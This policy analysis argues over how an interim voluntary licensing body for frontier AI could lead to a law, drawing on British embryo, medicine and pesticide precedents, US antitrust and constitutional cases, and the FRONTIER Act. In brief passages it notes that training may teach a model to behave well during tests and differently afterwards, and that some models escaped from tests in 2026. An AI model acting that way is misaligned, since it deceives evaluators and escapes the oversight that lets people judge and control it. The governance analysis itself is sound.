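A visitor from the VLA could check the 14-day limit by counting days. An AI licensing body would have to test what a model can do, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that there is less agreement about what to measure in AI than in medicines or aircraft. Developers' tests often look for dangerous capabilities without establishing that a model is safe or reliable, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If a test finds no dangerous capabilities, the model may be harmless, or the test may have been too poor to detect them.

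Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons to expect poor tests. People who attack a model to find its flaws mostly try scenarios someone has already imagined, much as bank stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

An AI body could instead copy the best feature of the 14-day limit by choosing rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the computing power used in training or a minimum number of days for outside testing. But an AI limit has to follow the actual danger, whereas the 14-day limit could be somewhat arbitrary and still do its job because an embryo did not become dangerous on day 15. If an AI limit is set in the wrong place, developers can obey it perfectly and still cause a disaster.

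*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes another option, drawn from nuclear regulation, which would require developers to demonstrate that their work keeps certain risks below set thresholds. Making developers responsible for producing the evidence seems right, but someone would still have to judge its quality. CAISI has some relevant experience, since its voluntary agreements cover biological risks as well as hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

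#### Work inside the company

Outsiders could not tell whether a laboratory was growing an embryo for 13 days or 15. A public AI release is much easier to see. Training may be visible too, since a frontier model needs so much computing power that data centre operators could notice, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. But outsiders know little about what a developer's staff do with a model between training and release.

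A model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with drug development, where a failed product sits on the shelf and poses little danger. Someone could steal an unreleased model, and in 2026 some models escaped from tests. A body that reviews only finished products, as the Dunlop Committee mostly did, would act too late. The VLA licensed each research project before it began, which is a better precedent for overseeing models before release.

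#### Open models and developers abroad

The VLA could withdraw its approval and hope that a clinic would stop, but withdrawing approval from an AI model achieves very little once its weights are published. People who download the weights can also modify them, so the model that causes harm may be one that no reviewer tested. The VLA faced no comparable problem, because scientists who copied a published embryo experiment still needed a laboratory, skilled staff and human eggs.

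The VLA also did not need to control experiments abroad, because an unlicensed one did not put patients in London at risk. But people in London can use a foreign AI model the day it is released, and so can criminals. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine. They find Europe's experience with medicines encouraging. European countries once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, but they moved towards the stricter American approach instead of starting the race to the bottom that many people expect from such differences.

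#### Compared with what?

A supporter can fairly reply that all these failures would also occur without a voluntary body. A scheme that covers nine in ten developers can be worth having even if it is imperfect, and in the invented example it prevents most of the risk from the first year onward.

The reply works only if the scheme leaves the chances of a law unchanged or improves them. If it reassures politicians enough to delay a law by eight years, the tenth developer goes without oversight for those eight years. The reply also fails if people treat a voluntary licence as proof of safety and take risks with licensed models they would otherwise avoid. The remaining failures are therefore tolerable for a short period but hard to defend over a long one. The VLA's six years were tolerable because one bad clinic could do only limited harm.

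### A developer that stays out

Suppose a privately funded American company is about to finish a closed frontier model. A voluntary licensing body asks for a month to test it, but the company declines because a rival is about to launch. The following table compares what the VLA could have done about a private clinic with what an AI body could do about this company.

| | The VLA and a private clinic | An AI body and this developer |
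|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Might hear from colleagues or patients | Would see the launch, and might hear earlier from a data centre |
| Checking the work | Could visit only with the clinic's consent | Could test the public version without consent, but not what staff use internally |
| Publicity | Could leave the clinic off its list of approved centres | Could publish its test results within days |
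| Customers | Had little influence over paying patients | Could ask governments and large companies to buy only licensed models |
| Suppliers | Had no suppliers willing to cut off the clinic | Could ask insurers and data centres to favour licensed developers |
| The state | Could tell ministers, who had no power to close the clinic | Could tell officials, who might use export controls |

The AI body would have many more options, but whether they are enough to persuade a company to apply depends on how much the delay would cost it. Suppose a month's wait for a licence would cost a company $60 million, while going without one would cost it $20 million in lost government contracts and $15 million in higher insurance premiums. Going without a licence costs less, at $35 million, so the company launches unlicensed. If data centres also gave licensed developers priority, and losing that priority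 cost the company another $40 million, the total would rise to $75 million and the company would apply.

The decisive pressure in this example comes from suppliers, as it did for British pesticides. The pesticide scheme broke down because the European Commission treated the suppliers' agreement as a restriction of competition. AI companies that agreed to cut off an outsider would run a similar risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments could require developers to carry insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers, which could protect cooperation on safety from competition law. The idea is sensible, but only a legislature could impose it, so the scheme would have a statutory element from the start.

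The timing is worse than it appears in the table, because most of these responses happen after the company has released a model that nobody outside it has tested. If the company had published the weights, the AI body could still embarrass it but could not undo the release. A Chinese company might also have no American contracts or insurance to lose.

### Whether a voluntary stage leads to a sound law

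Carpenter and Ezell offer some support for starting with something weaker than full licensing. They think that the conditions for approving AI models the way regulators approve medicines may not exist yet, but that governments could learn from lighter rules and better tests. American drug law developed this way. From 1906 officials could act against a medicine only after it was on sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their medicines worked. These were all statutes, so they are evidence that a weak law can lead to a better one. For a voluntary scheme, the best evidence is still the British minister's statement that four years of the Dunlop Committee's work had improved his medicines bill.

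Legislators can learn from a framework only if they can see how it works. The American framework is secret, so members of Congress have not read its procedure and cannot improve on it.

The more serious objection is that no law follows. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked, and says the government announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start". But some supporters hope for something other than a statute. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

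The US government has made no commitment to legislate on frontier AI like the one British ministers made on embryo research, so a long delay like the one with pesticides is more likely there than a repeat of the 1990 Act. Carpenter and Ezell add that a gradual approach is riskiest when the worst outcomes are hard to reverse, because a disaster during the learning period may leave nobody able to use the lessons. A voluntary stage could still help if it produced public evidence and a government had already committed to passing a law. Without that commitment, the fifth premise is the weakest of the five.

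### The closest case on each comparison

Embryo research is one of only a few precedents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found few attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology themselves, mainly because such technologies are rare and governments developed many of them. Vermeer, whom *Beyond Training* cites, thinks that past approaches to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each hold partial lessons for AI, but that none is a complete template. The voluntary schemes also offer only partial lessons.

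| Comparison | Closest case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of practitioners | British embryo research | A body could know every leading laboratory |
| Public or private money | British medicines | Private companies with a powerful public customer |
| Rivalry between firms and countries | British pesticides | Firms that followed the rules lost sales to those that did not |
| Whether outsiders can see a breach | British medicines | Sale is public, but development mostly is not |
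| Whether anyone can measure the limit | Early genetic engineering | Experts disagreed about the danger and kept revising the rules |
| Use inside a company before release | American genetic engineering companies | Private work with little outside checking |
| Openly released weights | None | No earlier product was so easy to copy and so hard to recall |
| Developers abroad | British pesticides | Imports escaped an agreement among domestic firms |
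| Wide or irreversible harm | Nuclear power | One operator's accident can harm strangers and discredit the whole industry |

British embryo research is the closest precedent for frontier AI only in the number of practitioners. The pesticide industry resembles AI in both competition and foreign supply, and its voluntary scheme needed a statute once cheap imports arrived.

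## How an interim licensing body for frontier AI could lead to a law

The American government has not promised to legislate on frontier AI, so the founders of an interim licensing body would have to design it to make a law easier to pass and harder to delay.

### Seven design choices

Whoever founds and pays for the body will influence most of its other features. Simpson, Ortega and Trager look mainly to industry consortia. Developers could set up a body quickly and staff it with people who understand the models, but they would control the budget of the body that licenses them. The Federation of American Scientists would rather have federally funded research centres check the government's tests. Public money avoids this conflict of interest, but an administration that disliked a licence refusal could cut the budget. Paying the whole grant upfront would make that harder.

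In 1990 Parliament chose a lay majority with a minority of experts. That would suit an AI body too, though it would give up some expertise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, argues that a credible government evaluator has to hire from the leading laboratories because few people elsewhere have the expertise. The evaluator therefore needs cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff out of decisions in which they have an interest. Such rules further reduce the small number of candidates.

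The groups that asked the White House to publish its framework would presumably want an interim body to publish its rules and refusals. Legislators need to see the rules to copy them, and a list of approvals alone does not show how strict a body is. But criminals may learn from a notice of refusal that a model is good at something dangerous, and rivals may learn that a competitor is in trouble. The body could announce a refusal with general reasons and release the details later.

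Inspection rights matter more for AI than for medicines, since a model can do damage before its release. Developers have so far preferred agreements that let them choose the evaluators and redact their reports. Inspectors who arrive unannounced and see everything would find more. But each extra person with access gives thieves another way to reach the model's weights.

People who fear that the voluntary stage will never end want a *sunset date*, when the licensing body would close. This pushes Congress to decide, but if Congress does nothing, the body closes after companies and the public have come to rely on it. A developer that expects to be refused a license near that date may also wait for the body to close. Allowing one renewal, only after a public report to Congress, would reduce both problems without letting the scheme run for decades.

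A *statutory backstop* is the best way to deal with a developer that refuses to join or breaks the rules. The administration already has one in export controls, which it can use without publishing a reason. A narrow emergency power that required the government to publish its reasons would be fairer, but Congress would have to pass it, and developers could reasonably say that their participation was no longer entirely voluntary. Congress might still pass a short law containing only that power years before it passes a full licensing system.

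The easiest choice is a *duty to hand records to the successor*. The sponsors of the British embryo authority later agreed to destroy unsuccessful applications, whereas the 1985 pesticides Act, as amended, refers to information that companies supplied under the voluntary schemes. An AI body could ask every applicant to consent in advance to the transfer. Developers might then disclose less, because a regulator that could fine them would eventually read their files. The law could ease that concern by letting the regulator use old records to write rules but not to punish earlier conduct.

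### Where approval fits AI badly

An interim body would practise for approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and they argue that the two reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would otherwise gather, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods. Drug companies also have a long-term reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the regulator has not yet approved. AI developers release new models every few months, so they should have the same incentive if the body's refusals have real consequences.

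Carpenter and Ezell find four areas where the model fits frontier AI badly.

First, a drug is a particular molecule, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or release its weights. It is unclear when such a change creates a new product that needs another review.

Uncertainty about harm is probably the hardest to fix. Drug regulators know, for instance, that many medicines strain the liver, and they have well-tested ways of measuring the damage. For AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone probabilities for each item. (Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.)

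The risks may also spread from one user or system to others, so a trial on willing participants cannot contain them. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public, in which case an approval given to the first covers only part of what reaches users.

These are good reasons not to copy drug law into an AI statute. An interim body could help by trying several definitions of a "new model" and abandoning those that failed.

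### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model breaks no American competition law. But if five rivals agree not to release models without a licensing body's approval, they have jointly restricted what they sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

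Safety is a weak defence for restraining competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to licensing. A gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a burner, and the maker alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Data centres that turned away an unlicensed AI developer would risk a similar lawsuit, particularly since Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of them and also sell AI models. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the reasons for such exclusions, so an independent body with fair procedures would have a better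 chance in court.

Developers would face the least antitrust risk if each signed its own contract with an independent body that kept its launch dates and prices confidential from the others. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether the act would cover an agreement to delay AI models.

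An antitrust exemption from Congress would be the most secure solution. Competition law ended the British pesticide scheme in its old form and led manufacturers to ask for a statute. AI developers could come to want one for the same reason, and American law allows competitors to lobby for it together.

### Constitutional limits on licensing models

The First Amendment protects free speech from the government, not from private bodies. A private licensing body could therefore refuse to license a model without raising a constitutional question, unless officials pressed companies to obey it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. An AI licensing body backed by officials could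 face the same charge.

A statutory licence is more directly open to the objection that it is a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts are very suspicious of such rules, but it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held by two to one that requiring an export licence for encryption code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated computer code as speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when it runs.

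On this reasoning, a rule about training looks most like ordinary regulation of industrial activity. A rule requiring approval to publish a model's weights is probably the most vulnerable to challenge, because publishing weights resembles publishing code. It would also be the most useful, since nobody can take back weights once they are published.

Good procedure would help a licensing law survive in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. An AI statute with short deadlines, published criteria and fast appeals would be easier to defend than the secret framework under Executive Order 14409.

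Congress could not simply turn an industry body into a regulator. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set labour terms for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the federal agency kept final decision-making authority. An interim body could therefore advise a regulator, but a government official would have to make the decisions.

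### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), that draft would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits.

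The June draft lost support because it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such laws, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal bill covers. This won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The narrower override would still displace parts of California's SB-53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

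The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
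| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the verifiers rather than the models. A verifier would submit its proposed methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, but developers would hire them and might avoid the strictest.

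Under the bill, developers would not need approval before releasing a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, even one used only inside the company, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there.

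Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The bill would therefore make it harder to repeat the June action against Anthropic, though officials might cite other grounds. It would also make the voluntary frameworks and audits legally required. The White House's pre-release review would probably continue.

An interim body would still have work to do after the bill passed. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover a dangerous model trained by a more efficient method until Congress amended it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects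 that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

Congress has made slow progress. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

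Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are then set to hold both chambers. This could help a stricter bill, but President Trump could veto it. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The MONITOR Act, which would replace voluntary review with statutory licensing, would face even more resistance because it requires approval before release.

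### The developers' own proposals

OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's voluntary testing a legal requirement for the most capable models before public release. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and their response. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a launch. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan thinks granting automatic permission after a missed deadline makes "mandatory" testing closer to advisory, and weakest when CAISI is busiest. A short extension would be better. Khan also warns against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, because neither system would work in the meantime. OpenAI argues against a veto because a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than one gatekeeper. That is a reasonable worry about an inexperienced agency, but without a veto, a developer could release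 a model that every evaluator considered dangerous.

Anthropic proposed a stronger system the same month. According to Khan, its Advanced AI Framework would have let the government block or reverse releases that failed safety tests, much like aviation regulation. Then, on 16 October, Politico published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and they would report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

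Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. He also feared that passing a weak law would forestall a stronger one. Voluntary schemes can also forestall stronger laws, and a weak statute may be worse because politicians can cite it as proof that they have acted.

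Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas from the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

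Requiring court approval would protect developers from officials with a grudge and might help the law survive a First Amendment challenge. But a judge could take days to act on a threat that spreads in hours. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, with a hearing afterwards, are a better compromise.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone furthest in combining voluntary rules with legal powers. Its AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applied to it.

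Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The code therefore operates under an existing statute rather than leading to one. Developers still do not need a licence to release a model.

Britain has no comparable law. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain would pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that principles should come before a British bill. The AI Security Institute's testing would remain voluntary in the meantime. International rules would help with foreign models, which no British statute can fully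 control, but agreement among the G20 could take years. In the 1980s precedent, ministers promised a statute while the voluntary embryo authority was still at work, but Burnham has not promised one for AI.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | Effect on voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act | Would have made frameworks and audits compulsory |
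| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Turns frameworks and audits into law; sits beside pre-release review; overrides some state laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Turns CAISI testing into law, without a veto; overrides some state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Gives outside evaluation a legal basis; overrides some state laws |
| EU AI Act | In force | Keeps a voluntary code under binding duties |
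| British principles | Under negotiation | Sit beside voluntary testing |

### Four positions

Anderljung and colleagues come closest to proposing a voluntary body as the first step, though they thought voluntary certification insufficient on its own. The best argument for starting this way is that nobody yet knows how to write a good test into law. A voluntary body could begin within months, correct its mistakes quickly and give a future regulator trained staff. This approach depends on a real prospect of legislation.

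One option is to legislate at once. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge wrote, "The frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails," and Trahan wants Congress to act before the next major incident. Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to join a voluntary scheme, and a statute can leave technical details to rules that officials update. A law will also take a year or more to start working after it passes, and waiting for better tests before legislating would add to that delay. However, legislators may write the wrong threshold into law or override state laws too soon.

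President Trump and the White House have so far supported only voluntary arrangements, and Londono welcomed the Joint Commitment as a path to self-regulation. Supporters of this approach can argue that companies will share more with officials who are not looking for violations, and that agencies can revise a voluntary framework in weeks. American developers also face foreign rivals that would not have to wait for a licence. The case for this approach is strongest if the dangers prove smaller than people feared, as happened with genetic engineering. If they do not, careless developers can still stay out of a voluntary system.

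**No approval of models.** Carpenter and Ezell note that libertarian writers, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opposed an FDA-style regime for AI. People blame a regulator for approving a harmful product but rarely for delaying a useful one, so it has reason to be too cautious. Approval also favours large companies that can afford the tests. Lawsuits can instead punish actual harm without making everyone ask permission. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval can coexist with liability, as it does in medicine. Khan adds that compensation does not undo a catastrophe, a serious objection where the harm could exceed what a company could pay.

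### An illustration of an interim body

The following American body and its figures are invented. Congress gives the body a three-year grant, and congressional leaders publicly commit to a vote on a licensing bill within two years. Its board has six lay members and five experts, none of whom works for a developer or owns shares in one.

1. **Joining.** Each developer signs a separate contract and deposits $120 million. In return, federal agencies favour licensed models for sensitive work. The contract gives the body a penalty without any statutory power.
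2. **Application.** Before a large training run, the developer submits its security plan. It applies again before using the model widely inside the company, and again before release.
3. **Inspection.** Staff test the model on the developer's premises for up to 30 days and can read internal incident reports.
4. **Decision.** The board grants a licence, attaches conditions or refuses. It publishes a short explanation and keeps the test questions secret. A separate panel hears any appeal within ten days.
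5. **Breach.** A developer that releases a refused model loses its deposit and its licence. The body also tells the Commerce Department, which decides for itself whether to use its existing powers.
6. **Handover.** When the law takes effect, the new regulator receives every application, including refusals. Licence holders in good standing can continue for a year while it reviews them.

The deposit is enough to deter an open breach. If launching a month early is worth $60 million, a developer that is certain to be caught loses twice what it gains. With a one in four chance of detection for unlicensed use inside the company, the expected loss is only $30 million, so the developer gains by breaking the rules. The body would need a larger deposit or more frequent inspections to prevent this.

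A developer could also decline to sign, and one that publishes its model weights abroad would have little reason to want American government contracts. If Congress misses the three-year deadline, the body returns the deposits, sends its records to the relevant committees and stops issuing licences. Developers would then decide for themselves again, but legislators would have three years of published licence refusals to consult.
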